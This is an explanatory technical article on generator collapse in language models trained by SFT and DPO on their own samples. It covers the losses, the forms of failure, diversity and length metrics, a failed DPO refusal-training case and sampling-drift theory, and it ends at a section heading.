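# Generator collapse when language models are trained by preference on their own outputs

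## Training on a model's own outputs: the losses, the loop and the ways it fails

A large language model first acquires its abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of mostly human writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, a stage called post-training. Much of the text for post-training now comes from language models, often from the model being trained. The model answers a set of prompts, a person or a scoring program judges the answers, and the developer updates the model on the result. A model's own samples are texts generated by the model or by an earlier saved copy of it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these samples raises the probability of chosen answers. A preference loss compares two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other.

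Both methods often raise scores on tests of mathematics or helpfulness. Both can also cause generator collapse, a severe loss of variety or coherence in the trained model's samples. The term covers failures as different as giving every fictional character the same name and repeating a single token until the output reaches the length limit.

### Tokens, endings and log-probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and any text that already follows it, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampling software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. The response ends when the software draws the end-of-sequence token, a vocabulary entry that prints nothing, or when the response reaches a preset length limit.

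The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The end-of-sequence token belongs in the product; *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) writes it as a separate factor, the probability of ending after the last visible symbol. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and then gives the end-of-sequence token 0.5. The one-word answer has probability 0.4, and the other 0.4 goes to longer answers that begin with the same word. If training lifts the ending probability to 0.9, the one-word answer rises to 0.72, although "Paris" is no more probable than before.

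This construction does not guarantee that a response ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives a toy model with two letters, a and b, in which only another b can follow a b. Every finite string that contains a b therefore has probability zero, and the missing probability belongs to strings that never end.

Training code works with logarithms of these probabilities. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The natural logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum of 200 terms of −0.693, or −138.6, which 32-bit arithmetic can handle. The sum also lets the training software compute each token's contribution to the update separately. Each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities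 than short ones, whatever their quality.

### The two losses

SFT needs a prompt and a response to imitate. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and target responses in the training set. The loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution over responses equals the distribution of the targets. SFT therefore copies proportions as well as content: if three in ten targets name a character Astrid, a perfectly fitted model does so three times in ten. A response outside the target set appears nowhere in the formula. It loses probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

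Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt. For each response it uses the log-ratio $d(y) = \log\,[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l)\big)\big].$$

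Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the model before preference training. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio measures how far training has moved a response's probability from its value under the reference model, and $\beta$ times the log-ratio is that response's score. The margin is the difference between the two scores, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$.

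Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the problem of maximising a reward $r$ minus a penalty, weighted by a positive number $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. The best model for this problem has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the best model's probability and the reference's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. A smaller $\beta$ allows larger departures from the reference. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the best model multiplies the reference odds between them by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

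A worked pair shows what the loss responds to. The log-probabilities below are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| | log-prob. of preferred | log-prob. of rejected | log-ratio, preferred | log-ratio, rejected | difference | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (equals the reference) | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −38 | −50 | +2 | −8 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Outcome B | −60 | −72 | −20 | −30 | 10 | 0.313 |

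In outcome A, the preferred response has become about seven times more probable than it was, while in outcome B it has become about 485 million times less probable. The loss is the same in both because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so lowering both equally does not change it. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred response's probability while the loss improves. The probability that both responses lose must go to other strings, which the loss does not measure.

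Two more properties of the formula matter for stability. DPO sums over tokens rather than averaging, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses, so long responses can contribute large differences. Among the variants, SimPO averages over tokens and IPO sets a target for the gap. The push on a pair also weakens as the margin grows. Its weight is proportional to 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 at the difference of 10 in the table, and less than 0.01 at a difference of 50. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline that raises one log-probability and lowers the other without this weight. Trained on fixed, human-labelled comparisons of summaries from another model, the baseline produced summaries that consisted almost entirely of the word "when".

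### One round of training

Each round begins with the developer picking a set of prompts and sampling several answers to each from the current model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual range as 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. A temperature below 1 sharpens the model's output distribution and one above 1 flattens it, so sampling limits how many unusual answers can reach the training set.

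Developers then score the model's answers. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. For open questions, developers mostly use a reward model, a network that outputs a number estimating how much people would like the answer.

The developer then turns scores into training data. For SFT, the developer can keep either the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four answers each, keeping the five highest scores overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another, so the model receives no training on the prompt whose best answer scored lowest. For a preference loss, the developer needs pairs of answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest on open questions. For mathematics,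 they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped any prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong. Only one answer in a pair needs to come from the model being trained. Chen and colleagues take the preferred answer from an existing SFT dataset and use the model's own answer as the rejected one.

After the update, the next round starts with the new model answering prompts. Studies differ in what carries over from one round to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) restarted every SFT round from the same initial model, so only the sampled text carried over. In their main DPO experiments, each round continued from the previous round's weights, so any damage to the weights carried over as well.

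Offline and online training differ in how often the sampling model is updated to match the model being trained. Lanchantin and colleagues define the distinction by $s$, the number of training updates between synchronisations. In offline training $s$ is infinite, because the developer draws all samples before training starts. In online training $s$ is 1, so every batch comes from the current weights. Values in between give semi-online training. The term "on-policy" is used more loosely. In reinforcement learning it means data from the exact current model, but Lambert notes that writers on preference training also apply it to samples from the checkpoint at which training began.

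### Why developers use own samples

The plainest reason to train a model on its own outputs is that human answers and rankings are expensive, while a model can generate a hundred candidate answers to a prompt very cheaply. A second argument is that a preference loss on text the model would never produce adjusts the probabilities of strings that never come up, whereas a loss on its own samples affects text it does produce. Lambert reports that work around Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models from 2024, supported including some answers from the model in training. Later practice weakens the case that such answers are required. The developers of Olmo 3 and of SmolLM 3 took their preferred answers from one outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and their rejected answers from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the contrast in quality matters more than the origin of the text.

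Developers also hope that a model can improve itself. Chen and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a public set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 by training it to prefer answers from Ultrachat200k, a dataset of dialogues generated with ChatGPT, over its own samples. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO on pairs made entirely of its own samples. Its accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline training and to between 57% and 59% with semi-online and online training, so fresh samples clearly helped on this test. These gains don't measure variety, because a model that gives the same correct solution every time can have perfect accuracy.

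### Four forms of failure

Take the prompt "Introduce a character for a short story in one sentence." The invented samples below show what each failure looks like.

Narrowing is a loss of variety among samples that may each still be good:

> Astrid is a botanist in Bergen.
> Astrid is a botanist in Oslo.
> Astrid is a marine biologist in Bergen.

A reader can detect generator collapse only by comparing many samples. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than a tenth of its invented people Astrid before any further training. The researchers then trained the model on its own samples and counted distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of valid answers. The average share was 24.1% at the start, 17.4% after SFT, 20.4% after offline DPO and 8.5% after online DPO.

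Part of that decline may simply reflect a larger number of valid answers, because the share of distinct items tends to fall as answers increase, and the starting model gave a valid answer only 45.5% of the time. In counts, the model produced about 1,390 different first names at the start, 2,210 after SFT and 1,160 after online DPO. Online DPO clearly narrowed the model, which gave fewer different names than at the start from more than twice as many valid answers, but this experiment is weak evidence that SFT did. Narrowing is also not limited to one loss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two model lines that learned from other models' text, and finds that one lost its variety during SFT and the other during DPO.

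Premature termination means that the end-of-sequence token comes before the answer is complete:

> Astrid is a

The words the model does produce are fine, but its probability of stopping has changed. As in the Paris example, that probability can change while the rest of the distribution barely does.

Repetition of one token is the most conspicuous failure:

> Astrid is a a a a a a a a a a a a

Collapse can arise from either kind of loss, and a model can do well on its training objective while its text is useless. *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024) describes GPT-2, an early language model, training on its own unselected output until it produced only repeated tokens. Its loss on that output was by then almost zero, since a repeated token is easy to predict. In preference training, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B with a ranking loss on fixed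 lists of driving decisions, which were not its own samples. The model learned to put the best item first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost every text it generated degenerated into the fragment "textt".

The remaining form consists of strings of unrelated words that can pass for language at a glance:

> Astrid lantern the quarterly softly beneath committee orange and therefore glass.

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned Granite-3.3-2B on its own samples, selected only by a quality filter. By the second generation the text was word salad, and by the third, 93% of samples contained long runs of symbols. The share of distinct four-word sequences stayed near its maximum throughout. Such text repeats nothing, so it scores as highly varied on a count of distinct phrases.

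These forms of collapse can overlap. Roe and colleagues trained models on their own samples to see whether a personality trait would grow. One SFT run ended up producing almost nothing but emojis, and some DPO runs drifted into ever shorter, repetitive sentences that were still roughly grammatical.

Researchers do not use the same terms for these failures. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, "generator collapse" means a loss of variety, even among good answers. Li and colleagues use "generation collapse" only for text that repeats, is nearly empty or cycles through the forms of one word. They call a general decline in quality diffuse degradation and do not count it as collapse. The same run can therefore count as collapsed in one study but not in another.

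### How this differs from model collapse

"Model collapse" is an older and better-known term for a different process. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define it as the decline of generative models when successive generations train on more and more synthetic data. Common patterns take up a growing share of the training set, rare ones disappear, and each generation starts from a slightly poorer distribution than the last. In the basic case, nobody scores the text or selects the best of it.

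Researchers usually measure the damage on real text. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports the perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text) of models trained over five generations on text generated by earlier generations of the same model. On held-out real text, the small Pythia-160M had 2.13 times the perplexity of a control trained on real data, and Gemma-2-2B had 1.46 times.

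The speed of such decay can depend on how the random seed is set during sampling. Liu and Han fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B for three generations on its own continuations. When all requests in all generations used the same seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When the seed changed with each generation, the share ended at 0.95. Repeated phrases after a few generations may therefore come from reused random numbers rather than being an inherent effect of training a model on its own samples.

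The GPT-2 and Granite experiments resemble model collapse, since no preference guided the choice of text. The literature also mixes the terms. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) uses "mode collapse" for both nonsense and endless repetition, and cites a founding paper on model collapse for it. But the causes differ. Variety disappears without selection because each finite sample misses some rare cases, whereas with selection the objective itself can favour less variety. Lanchantin and colleagues point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that a model that maximises reward alone can put all its probability on one of several equally good answers without lowering its reward. The penalty for moving away from the reference model counteracts this, and its strength depends on $\beta$.

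## Measuring variety, length and coherence before and during training

A developer has to track several metrics, because no single one detects narrowing, premature termination, repetition and word salad together. The same measurements should be taken on the starting model as on each later checkpoint. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already favoured the name Astrid before any further training, and a developer who measured only the finished model might attribute that preference to the training.

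The basic procedure is to fix a set of prompts outside the training data, draw the same number of samples for each prompt at every checkpoint, score each prompt's samples separately and average the scores. Pooling samples across prompts before scoring would hide a loss of variety within each prompt, because a model with one fixed answer to each of 500 questions still produces 500 different answers.

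### Counting different answers

Suppose a model answers one prompt 16 times, and the samples fall into three groups of 10, 4 and 2 identical answers. The share of unique outputs is 3/16, or 0.19. It would also be 3/16 if 14 samples were identical and the other two were each different, even though that model's answers would be less varied. The measure also counts two answers as different when only a comma has changed.

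Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, split diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items spread over them) and disparity (how different the kinds are from each other). The share of unique outputs depends on variety alone. The effective number of answers adds balance. If $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$, it is the exponential of the entropy:

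$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) = \exp(0.294 + 0.347 + 0.260) \approx 2.46.$$

The 16 samples are thus about as varied as 2.46 equally common answers.

Measuring disparity requires a measure of similarity, which usually comes from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of samples. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced the Vendi score, which generalises the effective number. It starts from a table of similarities between all $n$ samples, with ones on the diagonal, and divides every entry by $n$. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are non-negative and add up to one, and they replace the $p_i$ in the formula above. When the groups have nothing in common, the non-zero eigenvalues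 are the group shares and the score is again 2.46.

| 16 samples in groups of | similarity between groups | unique share | mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 2.46 |
| 14, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 1.59 |
| 6, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 2.99 |
| 10, 4, 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 2.04 |

Mean distance is the most widely used embedding measure, but it rises more slowly as variety grows. When a large sample goes from four equally common, unrelated answers to eight, mean distance rises only from 0.75 to about 0.88, while the Vendi score doubles. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing variety, balance or disparity while holding the other two fixed. Several measures did better than mean distance on all three, and graph entropy, which summarises a network built over the embeddings, did best overall. That ranking is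 less certain to hold for 16 answers to one prompt.

Mean distance and the Vendi score often use the same embeddings, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Neither measures quality, so sixteen unrelated strings of nonsense can score very high. This is why Friedman and Dieng recommend using a quality measure alongside the Vendi score.

### When the words vary and the meaning does not

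Counts of distinct n-grams (sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens) need no embeddings. The plain ratio of distinct to total n-grams falls as text gets longer, because common phrases recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for this by dividing the distinct count $U$ by the count to expect from a random draw. In the version in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*,

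$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right]},$$

where $T$ is the total number of n-grams and $V$ the size of the model's vocabulary. The final score averages over $n$ from 1 to 5. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the denominator is about 990 for 1,000 n-grams and about 9,060 for 10,000. The correction is only partial, since real text reuses common words far more than a uniform draw does.

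EAD can also rise while the answers converge. These invented samples share no four-word sequence:

> Astrid is a botanist in Bergen.
> In Bergen, a plant scientist called Astrid goes to work.
> Meet Astrid, whose job is studying flora from her Bergen office.

All three would score as varied on a word-level measure, even though they describe the same character. Word-level and embedding measures can disagree widely. In one Olmo 3 model line, trained largely on other models' text, EAD on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a developer who tracked only n-grams would have recorded a gain in variety.

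Embeddings can place contradictory sentences such as "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" close together, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* adds a score from a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Values near 0 mean the answers imply one another, and values above 1 mean contradictions outweigh agreement. A high value may reflect differences of opinion or inconsistency.

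### Finding a correct answer in several attempts

For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.73.

Comparing pass@$k$ at small and large $k$ can reveal narrowing. A model that solves every problem in half its attempts has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. But pass@16 is almost 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. If pass@1 rises during training while pass@16 falls, the model has become more reliable on some problems and has stopped solving others that it used to solve occasionally.

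A model that repeats one correct solution to each problem has a perfect pass@k at every $k$, so pass@k cannot detect this narrowing. A developer can detect it by computing the embedding distance once on all samples and once on the correct ones only. If only the distance for all samples drops, training has removed varied mistakes, which is usually intended.

### Length, repetition and perplexity

Mean response length can be misleading. A model that returns nothing four times in five and loops until a 1,000-token limit on the fifth has a mean length of 200 tokens, the same as a model whose answers are all 200 tokens long. The developer should therefore also record the share of near-empty answers, using a threshold set before training, and the share that reached the limit without an end-of-sequence token. Checking for that token is the only way to tell an answer cut off by the limit from one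 the model ended too early, since both can stop mid-sentence.

The token limit can distort a comparison between models. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, compared their Brazilian-Portuguese model with four others and found that a 512-token limit cut off up to 32% of answers. Their model had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, while the others had 32,000 to 49,000, so the same number of tokens did not allow the same amount of text. They regenerated all the answers with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

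Sentence length can reveal damage that barely shows in a quality score. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained models by DPO to prefer their own recent samples over the initial model's, while GPT-4o-mini rated coherence from 1 to 100. In their representative DPO run, the ratings fell only slightly, but the average number of characters per sentence had collapsed by the fourth round.

The usual score for repetition within a response is one minus the ratio of distinct to total n-grams. "Astrid is" followed by twelve copies of "a" contains eleven four-word sequences, of which three are distinct, so it scores 0.73. Word salad scores zero because it repeats no four-word sequences. Long answers, song lyrics and program code contain legitimate repetition, so it is more useful to compare scores with those of the starting model's answers to the same prompts.

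Perplexity under the starting model measures how far the new text has moved from what that model would write. A frozen copy of the starting model assigns a probability to each token in a sample, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Word salad gives a high value, but the output of a narrowed model may not, because the one answer it keeps giving may be ordinary text.

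Repetition can make perplexity look excellent. Take a ten-token phrase that a model repeats twenty times, and suppose that the frozen copy gives each token a probability of 0.1 on the first pass and 0.99 on every later pass, when the pattern is obvious. The perplexity of the whole text is about 1.13, close to the minimum of 1. Roe and colleagues correct for this with block perplexity, which cuts out a short stretch of tokens, $w_1$ to $w_m$, hides everything before it and computes the perplexity of the stretch alone, written here as a product:

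$$\text{PPL}_{\text{block}} = \Big[\prod_{i=1}^{m} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big]^{-1/m}.$$

In the example, if each ten-token block gets the same probabilities as the first pass, every block has a perplexity of 10. The correction works less well on a single repeated token, because the pattern is visible even within a short block. The repetition score is therefore still needed alongside block perplexity. Ordinary text also has higher perplexity without its context, so a fair baseline is the block perplexity of the starting model's own samples.

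### Matching the samples

Most of these numbers change with the sampling settings, even if the model does not. If one of two answers is four times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, it is about 10 times as likely at 0.6, and the effective number of answers drops from 1.65 to 1.35. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses 16 samples per prompt and a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. Switching the base model from its recommended settings to these lowered its mean embedding distance by 11% and its EAD by 18%. The two sets of settings also differed in how many unlikely tokens they excluded, so the drops may not be due to temperature alone.

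The number of samples matters just as much. A model with only three possible answers has a unique share of 3/16 after 16 samples and 3/64 after 64. Pass@k can only rise with $k$, and the Vendi score cannot exceed the number of samples. If one model gives more valid answers than another, the developer should draw the same number of valid answers from each before comparing their variety.

The prompt format and any filters on the output must match too. In a small test, Menezes and colleagues gave an intermediate version of their model prompts in formats it had not been trained on. Its average token probability fell from 0.656 to 0.347, and it answered a question about photosynthesis with text about a photograph. A developer could easily mistake such output for damage from training. Menezes and colleagues ran this test with settings that penalise repeated tokens and forbid repeated three-token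 sequences. These settings suit a test of formats, but they would hide the loops that a repetition score should detect.

The bootstrap, a common way to compute error bars, underestimates diversity because it resamples the data with replacement, which creates duplicates. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) avoids this bias in a study of 73 website designs with a Vendi-type score of 12.0. Repeatedly drawing 66 designs without replacement gave a range of 11.0 to 12.8, while a jackknife, which leaves out one design at a time, gave a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0. In a training run with hundreds of prompts, resampling whole prompts avoids the problem because each prompt's set of answers stays intact.

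### Scoring given text and generating freely

Training software normally reports metrics computed by teacher forcing. It feeds the model a finished response from the training set and reads off the probability of each token given the preceding tokens in that response, even if the model would now choose different ones. The SFT loss, the DPO loss, the margin and the ranking accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score) are all calculated from these probabilities. None of them comes from free generation, where the model continues from its own output and one early token can therefore change the entire answer.

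DPO's ranking accuracy is especially easy to misread because its scores measure change since the start of training. Suppose a refusal has a log-probability of −60 and a harmful answer has −20. Training raises the refusal to −50 and leaves the harmful answer unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313 and the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the harmful answer is still about ten trillion times more probable than the refusal.

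The loss can also look perfect while generation gets worse. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that DPO's best solutions include models that give almost no probability to any preferred response in the training set. The Llama-2-7B model whose output degenerated into "textt" still ranked nearly every unseen list correctly.

### The DPO attempts on Manacá-1B

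Training measurements can improve while a model's generation stays the same, as happened with Manacá-1B, a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters. The model initially complied with harmful requests, and Menezes and colleagues tried three times to use DPO to teach it to refuse them.

Their initial attempt used pairs from an existing collection of harmful text, none of it generated by the model. It brought no improvement, and they describe the result as over-optimised. They then built pairs from the model's own samples, with a good refusal as the preferred response and the harmful answer they had observed as the rejected one. They ran this version twice with $\beta = 0.1$:

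| | shorter run | longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 3 |
| Training steps | 24 | 153 |
| Score of preferred response | about 0 | +0.85 |
| Margin | about 0.006 | 1.03 |
| Training accuracy | 0.56 | about 1.0 |
| Refusals on new harmful prompts | no effect | 0 of 16 |

The longer run made a typical preferred refusal about 4,900 times more probable, since a score of +0.85 at this $\beta$ is a log-ratio of 8.5. Yet the model refused none of the 16 new prompts, and none of four prompts from its training set. The researchers had loaded the trained adapter (a small set of added weights) without merging it into the model, so rounding during a merge cannot explain the result. Their explanation is that the margin compares two particular sequences, whereas behaviour depends on the first token the model generates. If compliance starts out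 overwhelmingly likely, a refusal can become thousands of times more probable and still almost never appear.

A DPO margin has no upper limit, so the margin of about 1.0 that Menezes and colleagues call perfect was not a maximum. Only the ranking accuracy had reached its maximum, and more training might have changed the output. The test was also small. With 0 refusals out of 16, a 95% Wilson interval for the true refusal rate extends to 19%.

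The third attempt trained the second generation of the model on other people's preference data, including about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers, but this did not make the model safe either. SFT on a dedicated set of refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general examples, did make it safe. Hugging Face's *Manacá-1B-Instruct* page reports that refusals of new harmful requests rose from 0% to 75% in the first generation, and that the second generation reached 97.2% on 218 prompts. Because the data differed as well as the loss, these results do not show that SFT is generally better than DPO for this purpose, but they do show that the model was large enough to learn to refuse.

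## Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own samples

SFT made Manacá-1B safer by raising the probability of refusals that the model had not produced before. When the targets are the model's own samples, the training set holds only answers the model already gives, in roughly the same proportions. Any lasting change must then come from imperfect sampling or fitting, or from the developer's choice of which samples to keep.

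### An update that averages to zero

Suppose a model answers a prompt with the single token A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. Each token has a logit, a raw score that the software converts into a probability. An SFT step on a sampled A raises A's logit in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and a step on a sampled B lowers it in proportion to 0.7. Over many draws the average push on A is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The same holds for every weight in the network and for answers of any length:

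$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, conclude from this that training a model on its own samples need not make it more certain of them. This holds only if the samples are unselected and drawn from the model's full distribution, at a temperature of 1 and with no unlikely tokens excluded. It also holds only at the weights that produced the samples, because after a few updates the remaining samples come from a slightly outdated model.

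Even when the average update is zero, sampling noise still moves the weights. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its present value, and shows that this noise can lower expected entropy. With two equally likely answers, the entropy is 0.693. A chance move to 60:40 in either direction lowers it to 0.673, so entropy falls even though the moves cancel on average. The proof assumes that entropy is concave along each update, which need not hold throughout a real network. Huang and colleagues also reversed the sign of the training signal, so that every sampled answer became less likely. Their theory predicts that entropy should still fall on average, through rare but large drops, and they observed such drops.

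### How fast sampling noise removes variety

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, calculated the loss for an idealised model that fits each finite sample perfectly. If 7 of 20 samples are answer A, the next model gives A a probability of exactly 0.35. Let variety be $H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, the probability that two independent answers differ. Every answer from the refitted model is a copy of one of its $N$ training samples. Two answers copy the same sample with probability $1/N$, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they copy separate samples, which differ with the old probability $H$. After $t$ rounds the expected variety is therefore

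$$\mathbb{E}[H_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^t H_0.$$

Four equally likely answers have a variety of 0.75. With 20 samples a round and no selection among them, expected variety still falls to 0.75 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.27, after 20 rounds.

The figure of 0.27 is an average over many runs. In any one run, answers drop out one at a time until only one remains. Seddik and colleagues prove that each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting probability, so an answer that starts at 1% disappears in 99% of runs. In this example, their bounds put the average time to reach a single answer between 20 and 286 rounds, and their simulations suggest that this time grows roughly in proportion to $N$.

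Larger samples slow the decline, but a constant sample size never stops it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves that, for unbiased estimation, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the round number to prevent collapse. In the four-answer example, average variety eventually falls to zero if the sample sizes are 20, 40, 60 and so on. If they grow with the square of the round number (20, 80, 180), average variety falls only from 0.75 to about 0.69, however long the process runs.

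Real fine-tuning usually stops well short of a perfect fit. $N$ is the number of answers sampled per prompt, so a developer who samples one answer to each of 3,000 prompts has $N = 1$. A perfect fit would then leave one answer per prompt after a single round. If each round moves the probabilities only a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the sampled shares, the factor becomes $1 - \eta^2/N$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $N = 20$, variety takes about 1,400 rounds to halve, rather than the 14 it takes with a perfect fit.

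Networks also add their own errors. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, points out that the perfect refit is the same process as genetic drift in a population of fixed size, and measures how trained networks depart from it. Small sequence models gave some probability to items absent from their training samples and lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator favoured its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted.

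### Repeated passes and truncated sampling

Ordinary training settings can narrow a model much faster than sampling noise does. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions once each, fine-tuned it on those answers, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. Their standard loop broke the conditions for a zero average in two ways. It trained on every answer twice, so the second pass trained the model towards an answer whose probability the first pass had already raised. It also used top-p truncation at 0.95, which samples only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. A single token reached that level, and was therefore always chosen, at 73% of sampling steps before training and 90% after five rounds, so the training data became less varied as the model sharpened.

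| Training loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 | 79.5% |
| Two passes, full distribution | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p 0.95 | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 94.4% |
| One pass, full distribution | 100.3% |

Entropy per token fell by 60% over four rounds of the standard loop. The run on half the answers took as many training steps as the single-pass run but lost more entropy, so less training alone does not explain the benefit of a single pass. Entropy stayed flat with one pass over samples from the full distribution, as expected from the zero average. But Sumit and colleagues ran that version with only one random seed, and five rounds are too few to rule out slow drift.

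Accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed under the standard loop, from 57.3% to 56.7%. On the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, it fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Sharpening can also be useful. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports that SFT on a model's own unverified samples improves its code, and that one sample per problem is enough. The procedure does not separate good programs from bad ones, so the temperature and truncation used for sampling are a likely source of the improvement.

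In an early example from 2024, *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* trained GPT-2 on its own output until the text broke down. The model generated a passage of up to 200 tokens, was trained on it for one step, and generated the next passage with the updated weights. Tokens were sampled at a temperature of 0.8 from only the 500 most likely, so each passage favoured tokens that already had a high probability. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the model was repeating whole claims by step 50 and cycling through variants of one sentence by step 100. The run ended in repetition at step 133.

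The repetition began sooner at higher learning rates, and larger models collapsed sooner, across sizes from about 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The effect of the learning rate makes sense because a larger step moves the model further towards the text it has just generated, including random quirks. But the experiment had no comparison run at a temperature of 1, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from the sampling settings and how much from noise. It is weak evidence that every model trained on its own samples will collapse.

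### What selection adds

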